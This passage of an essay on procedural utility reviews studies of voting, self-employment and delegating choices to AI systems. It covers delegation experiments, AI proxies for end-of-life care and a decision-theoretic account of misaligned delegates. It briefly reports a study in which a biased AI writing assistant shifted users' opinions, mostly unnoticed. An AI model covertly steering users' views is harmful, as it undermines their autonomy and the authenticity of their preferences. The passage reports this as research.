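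It also reverses Frey and Stutzer's finding about rights and use, since here the ballots themselves seemed to matter. But the two studies measured different kinds of satisfaction, so they don't directly contradict each other.

### Putting a price on a vote

In 1997, Werner Güth and Hannelore Weck-Hannemann tried another approach, offering people money for their votes to see what they would accept.

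The method is useful because a single vote has almost no instrumental value. Suppose a woman would gain 10,000 francs if her side won, and her vote has a one in a million chance of deciding the result. The vote's instrumental value is 10,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.01 francs. If she refuses to sell the vote for 50 francs, nearly all of the value she places on it must come from something else.

That something else is harder to identify. She may value having a say, but she may also feel a duty to vote or want to express her opinion. Or she may find selling a vote disgusting, in which case her refusal reflects her attitude to selling more than her attitude to voting.

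Research on unpopular building projects suggests that this last reason can be strong. Frey and colleagues describe a study in which offering money to people in a nearby village made them less willing to accept such a project, apparently because they saw the money as a bribe. In another study, researchers asked 900 people which ways of choosing a site were acceptable. Negotiation was acceptable to 79%, a referendum to 39% and a lottery to 32%. A system in which communities name the payment they would want was acceptable to 20%, and one in which communities pay to keep the project away was acceptable to 4%.

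The figure for referendums may be low because people who want a say over their own surroundings don't want everyone else to have one too. A village can say no in a negotiation, but the rest of the region can outvote it in a referendum.

### Being one's own boss

A self-employed person has more direct control than a voter, since she can make many decisions about her work alone. Matthias Benz and Bruno Frey compared self-employed people with employees in Britain, Germany and Switzerland, using surveys that question the same people repeatedly. According to Frey and colleagues, the self-employed were more satisfied with their jobs, even when the researchers allowed for pay, working hours and many other job features. Among employees, those in large firms were less satisfied than those in small ones. Benz and Frey take both findings as evidence that people dislike being subject to hierarchy.

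The main objection is that surveys don't record everything that makes a job pleasant. Suppose a baker leaves a factory to open her own shop, and her pay and hours stay the same. She now chooses what to bake, but she may also have a shorter journey to work, more varied tasks and customers who thank her. If she is happier, we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from deciding for herself. The same problem applies to small firms, which may have friendlier colleagues as well as fewer layers of management.

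Frey and colleagues admit that nobody can hold all of these features constant. They also admit that the freedom of being one's own boss could count as an outcome, because a self-employed person has fewer restrictions on what she can choose. They prefer to call it procedural because it comes from a different way of making decisions. But the baker may like her freedom because it lets her bake better bread, and that part of its value is instrumental under either label.

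People also choose to become self-employed, and those who do may be unusually fond of independence, so the result may not apply to a typical employee. Someone who has given up a secure job to open a shop also has a big decision to justify. If choosing a holiday destination can make people rate it more highly, choosing a career might too, even if the daily work involves no more freedom than before.

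Benz and Stutzer (2003), in *Do Workers Enjoy Procedural Utility?*, made a narrower comparison, among employees only. They used a survey of 22,622 British employees in 1,774 firms to study satisfaction with pay, where the main outcome, how much a person earns for her work, is easy to measure. Employees who had regular opportunities to give managers their views on pay were more satisfied with it than others on the same pay in comparable jobs.

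This removes only some of the problems with the evidence on the self-employed. Managers who ask for their employees' views may also be kinder, or better at explaining pay decisions. These employees were also only consulted, and the manager still set their pay.

Benz and Stutzer asked about satisfaction instead of looking at wages because wages may not reflect how much workers value having a say. Workers may accept lower pay in return for a say, but having one may also make them work harder, which lets the firm pay them more. The two effects could cancel out, so two firms might pay the same wage even though workers greatly preferred one of them.

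### The same rule from a vote or a computer

The best way to deal with hidden differences between people is to choose randomly who gets a say. In *Institutions and Behavior*, Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010) did this with 276 Brown University students, divided into groups of four.

The students first played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, each time with a randomly chosen member of their group. In this game, two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each is tempted to defect. The table shows what a player earned in points, with 50 points worth a dollar.

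| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | 50 | 10 |
| She defects | 60 | 40 |

Defecting pays better whatever the other player does. By the tenth round, only 7% of the students were still cooperating.

Each group then voted on a new rule that would fine anyone who defected against a cooperating partner, cutting her earnings from 60 points to 48. The fine makes cooperation worthwhile, but only for a player who trusts her partner. If *p* is the probability that the partner cooperates, she should cooperate when

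*50p + 10(1 − p) > 48p + 40(1 − p)*

This requires *p* to be above 30/32, or about 94%. So a group can adopt the fine and still end up with everyone defecting, because nobody expects the others to cooperate.

After the vote, a computer decided at random whether to count it. If it did, the majority won, and the computer broke any ties. Otherwise the computer ignored the votes and decided at random whether to impose the fine. The students learned whether the fine applied and whether the vote or the computer had settled it. This table shows how many of them cooperated in the next round:

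| | Fine, by vote | Fine, by computer | No fine, by vote | No fine, by computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students who had voted for the fine | 82% | 58% | 24% | 24% |
| Students who had voted against it | 41% | 42% | 15% | 4% |
| All students | 72% | 50% | 18% | 15% |

The bottom row is misleading because the columns contain different mixes of people. In the groups that voted the fine in, 76% of members had supported it, compared with 52% in the groups where the computer imposed it. Supporters cooperate more under a fine than opponents do, so the first groups would have cooperated more even if the computer had imposed the fine on them.

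The top row avoids this problem. It includes only students who wanted the fine, and chance decided whether the computer counted their group's votes. In the first two columns they all got the fine and faced the same payoffs, but 82% cooperated when their group had chosen it and 58% when the computer had. Among students who opposed the fine, cooperation at first didn't depend on who had chosen it. For a few later rounds they too cooperated more under a voted fine, partly because they kept meeting supporters who cooperated.

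Dal Bó and colleagues use these figures to split up the total effect of a voted fine. Cooperation was 55 percentage points higher in groups that voted for the fine than in groups that voted against it. About 4 of these points arise because the first groups contained more supporters. The fine itself, when the computer imposed it, would have raised cooperation by about 35 points in groups with that mix of members. The other 15 or so come from the group's having chosen the fine. (Dal Bó and colleagues give 36 and 14, but the rates in their table work out at 35 and 15.)

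### Did the vote matter, or the news it brought?

A supporter whose group adopts the fine learns that at least one other member wanted it. To cooperate, she needs to be 94% sure that her partner will too, so this information alone might be enough to change her choice, even if she doesn't care who made the rule.

To test this, Dal Bó and colleagues ran further sessions with 148 other students. This time, the computer nearly always imposed the fine and told each group whether at least two or at most two of its members had voted for it. Of the supporters who learned that there were at least two votes, 62.5% cooperated. Without that information, 58% of supporters cooperated, and 82% did when their group had chosen the fine. The information therefore explains about a fifth of the effect. The comparison is imperfect because the new sessions took place three years after the original ones and students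 weren't randomly assigned to the old or new sessions.

Their other test had a more puzzling result. Supporters with high scores in a standard maths test cooperated about equally often whether the group or the computer had chosen the fine (77% and 76%). Among those with lower scores, 86% cooperated when the group had chosen it and 38% when the computer had. This counts against the explanation based on news, because the researchers had expected students who were good at maths to draw more conclusions from the vote and therefore to react most. It also suggests that many people didn't care who had made the rule. The groups were small, so the exact figures may not mean much.

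Supporters might also have cooperated less under the computer's fine because they resented having their votes ignored. The right-hand columns give some evidence against this, because when there was no fine, supporters cooperated equally often whether they had lost the vote or the computer had ignored it. But cooperation was so low without the fine that resentment couldn't have lowered it much further.

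A later paper, *The Democracy Effect*, corrects for the mix of voters differently. It weights supporters and opponents by their share of all participants, whatever their group decided. With the figures above, this lowers cooperation under a voted fine from 72% to about 63%, still well above the 50% under the computer's fine. The paper confirms the effect in the original data but finds none in a new experiment where people did real work and their pay didn't depend on anyone else's effort.

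That result suggests that the vote was useful because it helped people to coordinate, which is an instrumental benefit. In the game with the fine, cooperating is worth it only if others cooperate too, and a joint decision may assure people that they will. Someone whose pay depends only on her own work doesn't need that assurance. A taste for making one's own rules should have shown up in both experiments, unless it affects how people feel without affecting how hard they work.

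### What each method can measure

Dal Bó and colleagues measured how often people cooperated, which is a poor indicator of procedural utility. A student might cooperate more when her group chose the rule, yet like the rule no better. A student who voted against the rule might hate being outvoted by her own group and still cooperate as often as she would have if the computer had chosen it. The researchers did not ask participants to pay for a vote or to say how satisfied they were with the rule.

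The laboratory studies of control premiums measured how much people would pay to choose, and the best of them ensured that choosing couldn't get people a better outcome. No survey of voters or self-employed people isolates the value of choosing nearly as well. But a survey can pick up benefits that people wouldn't think to pay for, or drawbacks they don't foresee. Someone might pay to be her own boss and then find that she worries about the business every night.

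The methods also involve different kinds of control. In the lottery experiments, one person chooses for herself, while a voter has a small share in a decision that binds everyone, including people who voted the other way. Someone could care a lot about having an equal vote and still be happy to let a friend order her lunch, so we can't use the value of one kind of control to estimate the value of the other.

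An employer could combine the strengths of these methods by asking every department to vote on how to share out the summer weeks, then choosing at random which votes to count. She would set the rule herself in the other departments, and some of them would get the rule they had voted for anyway. After the summer, she could ask staff in those departments, and in the ones whose vote had counted, how satisfied they were. As long as the rule worked equally well in both groups, a difference in satisfaction would show how much staff valued having decided it themselves. However, she would have to tell people that she had ignored their votes, and some of the difference might be due to that.

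## What people do when the other chooser is an AI

Suppose the office worker's firm lets staff hand the choice of their summer week to an AI system. If she declines, she may value choosing for herself, or she may just not want a machine to choose for her. Researchers call the second reason algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it does better than a person. The term comes from a 2015 paper by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, who found that this reluctance grows after people see the algorithm make a mistake.

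Offering people both a human delegate and an algorithm helps tell the two explanations apart. Someone who only dislikes algorithms should be happy to let a competent person choose, while someone who wants to choose for herself should refuse both.

Even then, people may have other reasons not to delegate. They may misjudge how good a delegate is or doubt that it will act in their interest. They also take a social risk with a human delegate, who may let them down or think less of them for handing over the choice.

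### When both delegates do better

In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) ran two laboratory experiments with real payments, one on hiring and the other on forecasting. Participants stated separately how willing they were to delegate to an AI and to a human. They delegated too little to both, even when they knew the delegates performed better, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the human.

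The same participants judged both delegates, so the gap can't come from one group being more trusting. Algorithm aversion can't easily explain the gap either, since it should have pushed people towards the human. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf suggest that people may avoid AI more because they generally prefer to make their own decisions than because they distrust it.

It is less certain that people kept their choices because they like choosing. Participants were told how well the delegates perform, but a participant could believe the figures and still think she is an exception who does better. That overconfidence would make her keep the choice from both the human and the AI. The comparison also doesn't show what people disliked about the human delegate. It could have been the social risk, or a suspicion that a person would make less effort than a machine.

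Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues' experiments with coloured shapes also show little sign of algorithm aversion. People delegated about equally often whether they thought the advisors were earlier participants or algorithms, though the two versions of the task differed in other ways.

### Handing over a moral decision

Earlier research suggested that people especially dislike machines making moral decisions. In much of it, people judged imaginary cases as outside observers. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) instead gave people a real decision in two experiments with 5,639 participants.

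Each participant chose between a $5 donation for a mosquito net to protect one child from malaria, which was the default, and a $7 donation for vitamin A supplements for seven children. The choice didn't affect participants' own pay, and the researchers carried it out for one person in ten. Before choosing, some participants could delegate the decision to another participant, and others could delegate it to an AI.

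| | Delegated to a human | Delegated to an AI |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment (800 people, mostly students in Karlsruhe) | 6.75% | 17% |
| Second experiment, real donation | 15.9% | 29.7% |
| Second experiment, hypothetical donation | 20.7% | 25.9% |

The second experiment used German and US samples chosen to resemble the general population. More people chose the AI in every row. Its lead was about 14 percentage points when the donation was real and 5 when it was hypothetical, so a survey of hypothetical dilemmas might have missed most of it.

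In the first experiment, participants explained their decisions in their own words. Of the 68 who delegated to the AI, 13 said they wanted to hand over responsibility, as did 12 of the 27 who delegated to a human. The group offered the AI and the group offered a human were the same size, so about as many people delegated for this reason in each. Many more people delegated to the AI because they thought it would make a better decision. Thirty gave this reason for choosing the AI, and one gave it for choosing the human.

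Hüholt and Szech suspect that some people talk themselves into this belief. In the second experiment, they asked participants to rate an AI's ability to make such decisions on a scale from 1 to 5. When participants could delegate to a human, the average rating was 2.47 whether or not the donation was real. When they could delegate to an AI, it was 2.63 for a hypothetical donation and 2.81 for a real one. Participants were randomly assigned to these versions, so the situation itself must have changed the ratings. Hüholt and Szech believe that people who want to avoid a real decision have a motive to think well of the AI.

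However, people gave these ratings after making their decision, so those who delegated to an AI may have given higher ratings to justify their choice, an effect known as choice-induced preference change. The shift is also small, and all of these averages are below the midpoint of 3.

These experiments didn't control for competence. The researchers deliberately told participants nothing about how the AI worked or how good it was, and participants rated only the AI, so we can't compare those ratings with what they thought of the human delegate. Hüholt and Szech had in fact trained the AI on the decisions of participants who chose for themselves, so it imitated what people do. In a further check, they told participants that the other person had already decided and would have nothing more to do. The results were similar, so people weren't avoiding the human just to spare them the burden.

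Participants who considered a hypothetical donation never had to say which charity they would pick, even if they kept the decision. A real decision therefore involved more work as well as more responsibility, and people may have used the AI to avoid the work. Delegation did rise with difficulty, from 16.8% of those who found the decision very easy to 41.0% of those who found it very difficult. But avoiding work can't be the whole explanation, because people delegated less to a human when the donation was real.

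About 70% of participants kept the real decision for themselves when they could have given it to an AI. There was no correct answer and delegating earned them nothing, so we can't say they delegated too little.

### Trading control for better results

*Beyond algorithm aversion* (Schaap and Bosse, 2025) tested how much control matters compared with results. Participants saw descriptions of a human expert and an algorithm side by side, with the same kinds of information about each. In the first experiment, 211 British adults imagined investing a tenth of their monthly income. The expert and the algorithm each offered an expected profit of either 3% or 21%, and each either gave the participant the final say or invested the money automatically.

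Participants then marked their preference on a scale from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm). A second experiment gave 210 people £1 to invest for real. In a third, another 210 imagined a dating service in which either delegate would find them a match, with an accuracy of 75% or 95%. (The paper gives a total of 841 participants, but these three samples add up to 631.)

The table shows how many points the average preference moved towards a delegate when that delegate offered better results or a final say.

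| Experiment | Better results from the algorithm | Better results from the human | Final say with the algorithm | Final say with the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined investment | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Real investment | 2.0 | 1.9 | Not significant | Not significant |
| Imagined dating | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

People found a delegate more attractive when they kept the final say, and the effect was about the same size whether the delegate was a human or an algorithm. This suggests they cared about control itself and had no special wish to keep it from machines. On average, they had no significant preference for either delegate when investing, and a slight preference for the human when dating.

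Whether people seem to care more about results or control depends on the size of the benefits that the researchers offered. Results mattered more for the imagined investment and control mattered more for dating, but the better investment delegate offered a profit of 21% instead of 3%. If it had offered 5%, control might have mattered more than profit. It is safer to compare the effects of a final say, which moved preferences about three times as far for dating as for the investment.

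Even that difference needn't reflect an intrinsic value of choosing. A final say has an instrumental benefit in dating, because it lets someone turn down a person she doesn't fancy, and neither delegate can fully predict whom she will fancy. In the real investment, a final say only let participants withdraw and keep their £1, and they expected to profit from going ahead. It therefore had little instrumental value, and it had no clear effect on which delegate they preferred.

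Showing participants both delegates' expected results controls for much of the effect of beliefs about competence, as long as participants believed the figures. Schaap and Bosse didn't separately control for trust in the delegates' motives or for social risk. Participants also couldn't reject both delegates and choose an investment or a date themselves, so the experiments measured the value of a veto, which gives less control than the right to choose.

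### An adviser people like and a delegate that may do better

People may want an AI's help without wanting it to decide. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, tested this with 243 people who bargained over coloured chips in groups of three. Each player privately valued the colours differently, so a good swap could leave both traders better off. Every group played three games, each with a different kind of AI help:

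- The Advisor suggested a move, which the player could accept or change.
- The Coach commented on a move that the player had drafted.
- The Delegate made the move itself, and the player couldn't veto it.

Players could also ignore the AI on any turn. The Advisor, the Delegate and the Coach all used the same underlying system. When asked which one they would want if they played again, 44% of players chose the Advisor, 19% the Delegate and 15% the Coach, and 21% wanted none of them.

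The researchers measured each group's gains as a share of the maximum possible in its game. In an earlier experiment without AI, groups had achieved 53.7% of the maximum. Access to the Delegate was associated with a further 8.4 percentage points, the Coach with 2.6 and the Advisor with 0.6. Zhu and colleagues describe a mismatch between what people prefer and what works best.

The evidence for that mismatch is weaker than it sounds. The Delegate's effect was significant before the researchers corrected for testing three kinds of AI (p = 0.033), but not after (p = 0.10). The true gain may well be smaller than the estimate, which puts groups with the Delegate at about 62% of the maximum, because the AI achieved only 59.5% in simulations where it played for all three people.

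People who preferred the Advisor also may not have been making a mistake. Much of the Delegate's estimated benefit went to other players, who received better offers. According to Zhu and colleagues, players who weren't using the AI gained 21.6% more when others delegated. Access to the Delegate had a small estimated benefit for the individual player, which was not significant even before the correction. A player who made her own decisions while the others delegated might have done very well.

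The preference question involved no money, and people's behavior in the games differed less than their answers to it. In games with the Advisor, 72% of people used it for at least one offer, compared with 65% in games with the Delegate.

Beliefs about competence could explain much of the preference for the Advisor. The instructions didn't tell players that the AI traded better than people, and anyone who doubted its skill had good reason to want to check its moves. One participant who rejected all three versions wrote, "I feel I can make better decisions on my own." The researchers measured trust in AI before the games, but asking people which version they want can't show whether they distrusted the AI or wanted control for its own sake. Players didn't have to worry about looking lazy or incapable, because the researchers hid the use of AI from the other players.

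Players also had 60 seconds per turn, and the AI took more than 10 of them to respond. This left players with the Advisor or Coach less time to consider its advice. Zhu and colleagues found that people often changed or ignored good suggestions, and called this a "human filter", but time pressure may explain some of it.

### Delegates that copy a person's tastes

If an AI always picked what its user would have picked, she would have no instrumental reason to choose for herself, unless using the AI had some downside. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, measured how closely an AI can match people's choices between lotteries. Their 267 US participants chose from 13 pairs of lotteries and then wrote instructions telling an AI how to choose for them. Later, they chose from 13 new pairs themselves.

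The researchers gave one copy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 only a participant's earlier choices, and another copy only the written instructions. The first picked the same lottery as the participant 74% of the time, and the second 71%. With no information about the participant, the AI matched 65% of choices. Results with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 were similar.

The AI's 74% match rate understates how well it served people. It matched 99% of choices when one lottery was much better and about 70% of the others. Some of the harder pairs were close in value, so a mismatch there may have mattered little to the participant, who might not have made the same choice twice. A standard economic model of risk attitudes, fitted to the same earlier choices, did about as well, matching 75%.

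Participants also had to decide which of the two AIs should choose for them. Among those for whom one AI did better than the other, 56% picked the better one, which isn't significantly more than the 50% expected from guessing. The mistakes came mainly from wrong beliefs about which AI would do better. Ellis and Huang paid participants for correctly guessing how many choices each AI would match, and 82% had picked the AI they expected to do at least as well as the other.

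This is the only one of these studies that paid people for accurate beliefs about both delegates. But participants couldn't keep the choice or give it to a human, so the experiment provides no evidence about social risk or how much people value choosing for themselves. Its main lesson here is that people can easily misjudge which delegate would serve them best, so an experimenter who doesn't ask about their beliefs may mistake a misjudgment for a preference.

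People may not want a delegate that copies them. In *Trust in interactions with AI systems*, Suraci, Cubitt and Starmer also let people delegate choices between lotteries. Most were willing to use an algorithm that always picked the lottery with the highest average payoff. Noticeably fewer used one that tried to pick what they would want, based on their previous choices. If people kept choices only to get the lotteries they liked, the copying algorithm should have appealed to anyone who doesn't always prefer the highest average payoff.

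Both delegates were algorithms, so a general aversion to algorithms can't explain the difference. The researchers also rule out dissatisfaction with the algorithms' choices as a main cause. Trust is a more likely explanation. Anyone can understand and check the rule of taking the highest average, but participants were told only that the other algorithm relied on "modern decision science", so they had to trust it without knowing how it worked. The comparison can't distinguish this explanation from another possibility, that people will leave arithmetic to a machine but resent it when a machine is supposed to know what they want.

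### Tasks people want to do themselves

An AI agent often takes over the work of choosing as well as the choice itself. If it plans a holiday, it also does the reading and comparing, which some people enjoy. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 US adults how much of certain everyday tasks they would want an AI to do if it could do them completely. The survey covered 45 tasks in nine areas of life, and each person rated one task from each area.

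On a scale from 0 (none of the task) to 4 (all of it), people wanted the AI to do the most for travel, averaging 2.40, and the least for mental health and emotional support, averaging 1.51. People who worried that automation would make their lives less exciting or fulfilling wanted the AI to do less. They feared losing what Wheeler and colleagues call the "experiential value" of taking part.

Worry was fairly weakly linked to automation. In a model that controlled for trust, expected savings and other differences, each extra point of worry was associated with 0.077 points less automation. The four-point difference between no worry and extreme worry was therefore associated with about 0.3 points less automation, and a four-point increase in trust in the AI with about 1.9 points more.

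This experiential value is a kind of procedural utility that people can get from doing a task, even without choosing anything. A keen cook may be glad to let an AI pick the recipe as long as she does the cooking, while someone else may insist on picking the recipe but let a machine cook it. A survey question about how much of a task people would hand over can't show whether they value the doing or the choosing.

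Wheeler and colleagues also report that people often want "bounded autonomy", where the AI does much of the work and a human makes the final decision. Their participants' written answers only partly support this. About a quarter asked the AI both to help them and to act for them, but only 8.8% explicitly kept the right to review, approve or overrule what it did. Others may have taken that right for granted.

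The survey controlled for trust but not for social risk, and it didn't measure beliefs about competence separately from trust. Its questions were also hypothetical. It didn't randomly give people more or less reason to worry about fulfilment, so we can't be sure that this worry caused them to want less automation.

On average, respondents trusted human workers more than AI agents (3.41 versus 3.02 out of 5), whereas people in the donation experiments preferred to delegate to the AI. A likely reason is that "a human worker" made respondents think of a travel agent or a nurse, while the donation experiments offered an unknown participant with no special skill. When Schaap and Bosse described a human expert and an algorithm on equal terms, neither had much of an advantage. The preference for AI delegates may therefore be partly a preference for an AI over an ordinary stranger.

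### Preferring the AI and still keeping the choice

Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf's participants preferred the AI to the human but still used it too little. These findings are compatible because a person can prefer one delegate to another and still prefer to choose for herself.

Suppose a correct decision wins 10 francs. People are right 60% of the time, and they can delegate to an AI or another person, each of whom is right 70% of the time. Keeping the choice earns an average of 6 francs, and delegating earns 7. Suppose also that everyone would pay 1 franc to avoid the social risk of relying on another person. Delegating to the AI is then worth 7 francs, and delegating to the person is worth 6. The table shows what four people would do if they placed different values on making the choice themselves.

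| Intrinsic value of choosing | Value of keeping the choice | If the delegate is an AI (7) | If the delegate is a human (6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 5.5 | Delegates | Delegates |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | Delegates | Keeps the choice |
| 1.5 | 7.5 | Keeps the choice | Keeps the choice |
| 2.5 | 8.5 | Keeps the choice | Keeps the choice |

All four prefer the AI to the human. Two use the AI and one uses the human, although each would earn more by delegating to either.

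Overconfidence can also lead people who place no value on choosing to underuse both AI and human delegates. If a woman wrongly believes that she is right 75% of the time, the AI 70% and the human 65%, she will prefer the AI to the human but still make the choice herself. Underuse of both is good evidence against algorithm aversion as the main explanation, but much weaker evidence that people value choosing for its own sake.

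The remedy also depends on which explanation is right. Better feedback about her own accuracy should persuade the overconfident woman to delegate, but it would not persuade the person in the bottom row, who already knows she is giving up a franc and considers it well spent.

### The missing price

None of these experiments with AI delegates measures what people would pay to choose for themselves between options they rank equal. Such a test would rule out overconfidence as the reason for paying.

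The closest evidence comes from simpler devices, such as the coin that Freundt and colleagues used and Meemann's random computer. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues used algorithms that did more than choose at random, but many of them were better at the task than the participants.

An experiment could give each participant two lotteries that she values equally and ask how much she would pay to choose between them herself if a stranger would otherwise choose for her. It could then ask for separate prices if the choice would otherwise be made by a coin flip or an AI.

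The AI would be the hardest delegate to present fairly. If participants thought it could spot an advantage they had missed, they would pay less to choose for themselves. If they suspected it served the company that made it, a concern Wheeler and colleagues asked about in their survey, they might pay more. The experimenters would need to explain how the AI picks, make clear that nobody gains from its choice, and check whether participants believed them.

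Freundt and colleagues' participants paid about twice as much to avoid having a stranger choose for them as to avoid a coin flip. If people would pay only the lower amount to avoid having an AI choose, that would suggest they mainly mind another person deciding for them. If they would pay close to the higher amount, that would suggest they mind any delegate that chooses for reasons, including one that isn't a person.

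## Whether an outcome selected by an AI is the same outcome

Next summer the office worker again gets the second week of July, but this time an AI system is involved in the choice. Her leave and pay are the same as in the summer when she picked the week herself. She may still have a reason to prefer that earlier summer, depending on what the AI did. The table lists five things it might have done and shows, for each, how closely the result would have followed her wishes if they had been different.

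| What the AI does | Week she gets | If she had wanted September instead |
|---|---|---|
| Books the week she names | July | She would have got September |
| Books the week it predicts she would choose | July | September, if it predicted correctly |
| Books the week it judges best for her | June | Whichever week it judged best |
| Shows her three of the ten free weeks and lets her pick | July | September, if it was among the three |
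| Proposes a week and books it if she approves | July | September, if it proposed that or she turned July down |

The week changes only in the third row, where the AI finds the June week she had overlooked, which is worth 330 francs to her instead of 300. In the other rows the culmination outcome is the same and only the comprehensive outcome differs. Under Broome's rule, this difference in process makes the outcomes different only if it gives her a good reason to prefer one to the other.

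### Carrying out her choice

If she tells the AI to book the second week of July and it does, she has made the choice and the AI has only replaced the form. She might miss filling in the form if she enjoys that, but most people would have no reason to care, so for them the outcome is the same as if they had filled it in themselves.

Few instructions cover every case. If a user asks an AI to book the second week of July and that week is already booked up, the AI may take the third week because it predicts that she would probably choose it. Following old instructions, such as a patient's written refusal of a treatment, also involves predicting the person's choice when the circumstances differ from those she had in mind.

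### Sen's authority that gets everything right

An AI that predicts her choice doesn't ask her anything. It looks at her previous summers and books July.

In *Development as Freedom* (1999), Sen imagines a much larger version of this, in which an authority decides where everyone works, what they produce and what they consume, and makes exactly the decisions they would have made freely. Everyone has the same job, income and goods as in a free market. Sen argues that something is still missing, because people no longer decide these things for themselves, and that they have good reason to prefer the market.

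In Sen's example, people both stop choosing and start obeying. Someone who hates taking orders would prefer the market even if she placed no value on choosing. The worker's AI gives no orders, and the worker can presumably change the booking. So the example is better evidence of a reason to reject a dictator than of a reason to reject a good predictor.

A defender of the predictor can add that delegating is itself a choice. Nobody appointed Sen's authority, but the worker may have asked the AI to pick her week and may be free to stop using it. If so, nobody has overruled her, and she can be what Ryan and Deci call "autonomously dependent" on the AI. This seems right as far as her autonomy is concerned.

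But she has chosen only who picks the week, and people value that less than picking for themselves. Participants in Freundt and colleagues' experiment were free to delegate, yet on average they would pay 67 points to pick a lottery themselves. If deciding who picks had been worth as much to them as picking, they would have had no reason to pay.

The argument also depends on her having chosen to delegate. If the firm switches the AI on for everyone and lets staff opt out, someone who never noticed the setting has not chosen to delegate.

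### Does a perfect match leave anything to complain about?

She may prefer to choose her own leave even if she has no grounds to complain about the predictor's choice. Another defence of the predictor is that it gave her July, which she would have picked herself, and if the match is perfect, she has indeed lost no leave and her week is no worse. Similarly, if a friend correctly fills in the last answer of her crossword, the finished grid is the same, but she may still wish he had left it to her.

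She also can't easily know that the match is perfect. To check the AI's pick, she has to work out what she would have picked herself, which is the work the AI was supposed to save her.

An outcome may also match what a person wants because the AI has changed what she wants. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, divide autonomy into competence (the ability to make informed judgements) and authenticity (which requires that a person's values be her own). They argue that people can't judge whether a new value fits who they are if they can't become aware of the change.

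In an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023), people wrote about social media with the help of a biased AI assistant, and their own opinions afterwards tended to reflect its bias. Only 10% noticed the bias when it agreed with what they already thought, and 30% when it didn't.

An AI that has shaped the worker's tastes could therefore match her choices as often as one that has learned them, but only the AI that learned them gives her what she would have wanted without it.

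### What an accurate predictor preserves

Kreps's diner books a table on Monday without knowing how hungry she will be on Friday. A restaurant that serves both steak and fish is worth 9 to her, while one that serves only one of them is worth 6. Suppose an AI orders for her at the restaurant that serves both. If it judges her hunger correctly, she gets a dish worth 10 or 8, an average of 9. If it gets her hunger wrong, she gets fish when she is very hungry (4) or steak when she isn't (2), an average of 3. If it is right with probability *q* in either mood, the menu is worth

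*9q + 3(1 − q) = 3 + 6q*

A predictor that is right half the time gives her 6, which is no better than booking the steakhouse. One that is right three-quarters of the time gives her 7.5, and a perfect one gives her 9. An accurate predictor therefore preserves the value of flexibility, as long as it estimates her hunger on Friday instead of relying on what she said on Monday.

Now suppose she would also pay 1 to order for herself. The menu is then worth 10 to her if she orders and at most 9 if the AI does. Better predictions can raise the value of the AI's order from 6 to 9, but not to 10, because the last 1 comes from ordering for herself and not from the dinner.

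### Speaking for patients who can't choose

The most serious use of such a predictor may be for patients who can no longer decide about their own treatment. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2026) had 15 people in Singapore train an AI to act as their proxy. The participants told it about their daily lives, their goals for care, and how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life.

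They then imagined five medical situations, from a treatable infection to having only weeks to live, and decided for each whether they would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart stopped. After each decision, they saw what the AI recommended and why, and gave it feedback for the next round.

The AI matched participants' original decisions in 56 of 75 cases, or 75%. In nine other cases, participants first decided the opposite but changed their minds after reading the AI's reasons. This raised the agreement rate to 86.7% (65 cases), which overstates how well the AI predicted their decisions.

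Even that may have depended little on what the AI knew about each person. Going by the decisions that Sim and colleagues list, a rule giving everyone the majority's answer for each situation would have matched 53. The rule relies on hindsight, since it uses the participants' own answers, but it needs no information about individuals.

An unconscious patient can't choose for herself, so the alternative to the AI is a relative or a doctor. Human proxies also misjudge patients' wishes, in about a third of cases according to earlier research cited by Sim and colleagues. One participant said she would trust the AI over a doctor, and sometimes over relatives who "want you to live no matter what".

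The defence that delegating is itself a choice is strongest here, because choosing and training a proxy may be the only choice a patient can still make. But she can't dismiss the proxy once she has lost capacity. One participant said her confidence would depend on how often, how deeply and how recently she had tested the proxy.

She also has to choose between a fixed instruction and a proxy that keeps learning. A fixed instruction preserves her choice, while a proxy can adapt if her values or the available treatments change. One woman wanted a "buddy" that would keep up with her as she aged, but she worried about letting it keep learning and still preferred the stability of a fixed legal document.

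### Picking something better

In the third case the AI books June, which is worth 30 francs more to the worker than July. It could instead have told her about the June week and let her choose. She would then have had both the better week and the choice. Booking it without asking makes sense only if there is no time to ask, if she would rather not decide, or if she is likely to ignore good advice.

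*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) sets out when it is worth letting an AI decide for a person. This depends on how accurate the AI's beliefs are, how closely its values match the person's, and its "reach", meaning the options it has that the person lacks. The June week is an example of reach if she couldn't have found it herself.

In one example from Herrmann and colleagues, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8. Opening it gives her an average of 2, so she opens it. Bob can look in another box and rule out one of the three values. If he shared her values exactly, letting him decide would give her an average of 2.33. But Bob's own payoff from opening is either 4 higher than hers or 3 lower, with equal probability, so he sometimes opens the box when he should leave it shut for her sake, or the reverse.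 Given the decisions they list for him, Alice would average 1.92, slightly less than if she decided herself, although Bob is better informed.

They distinguish between delegating one kind of decision and delegating every decision. For one kind, an AI whose values differ somewhat from a person's can still be worth using if its knowledge or reach makes up for the difference. To delegate everything, she must expect the AI to do at least as well as she would in every decision she might face, which requires near-perfect alignment.

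In this framework, only consequences have value. Finding 8 in the box is worth 8 to Alice whoever opened it, so she has no reason to want to decide for herself. If we add an intrinsic value of choosing, delegating everything becomes even harder to justify. In some decisions, she already knows the best option and the AI has nothing to add. If she places any positive value on making those choices herself, she would want to keep them, even if the AI shared her values perfectly.

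### The break-even point

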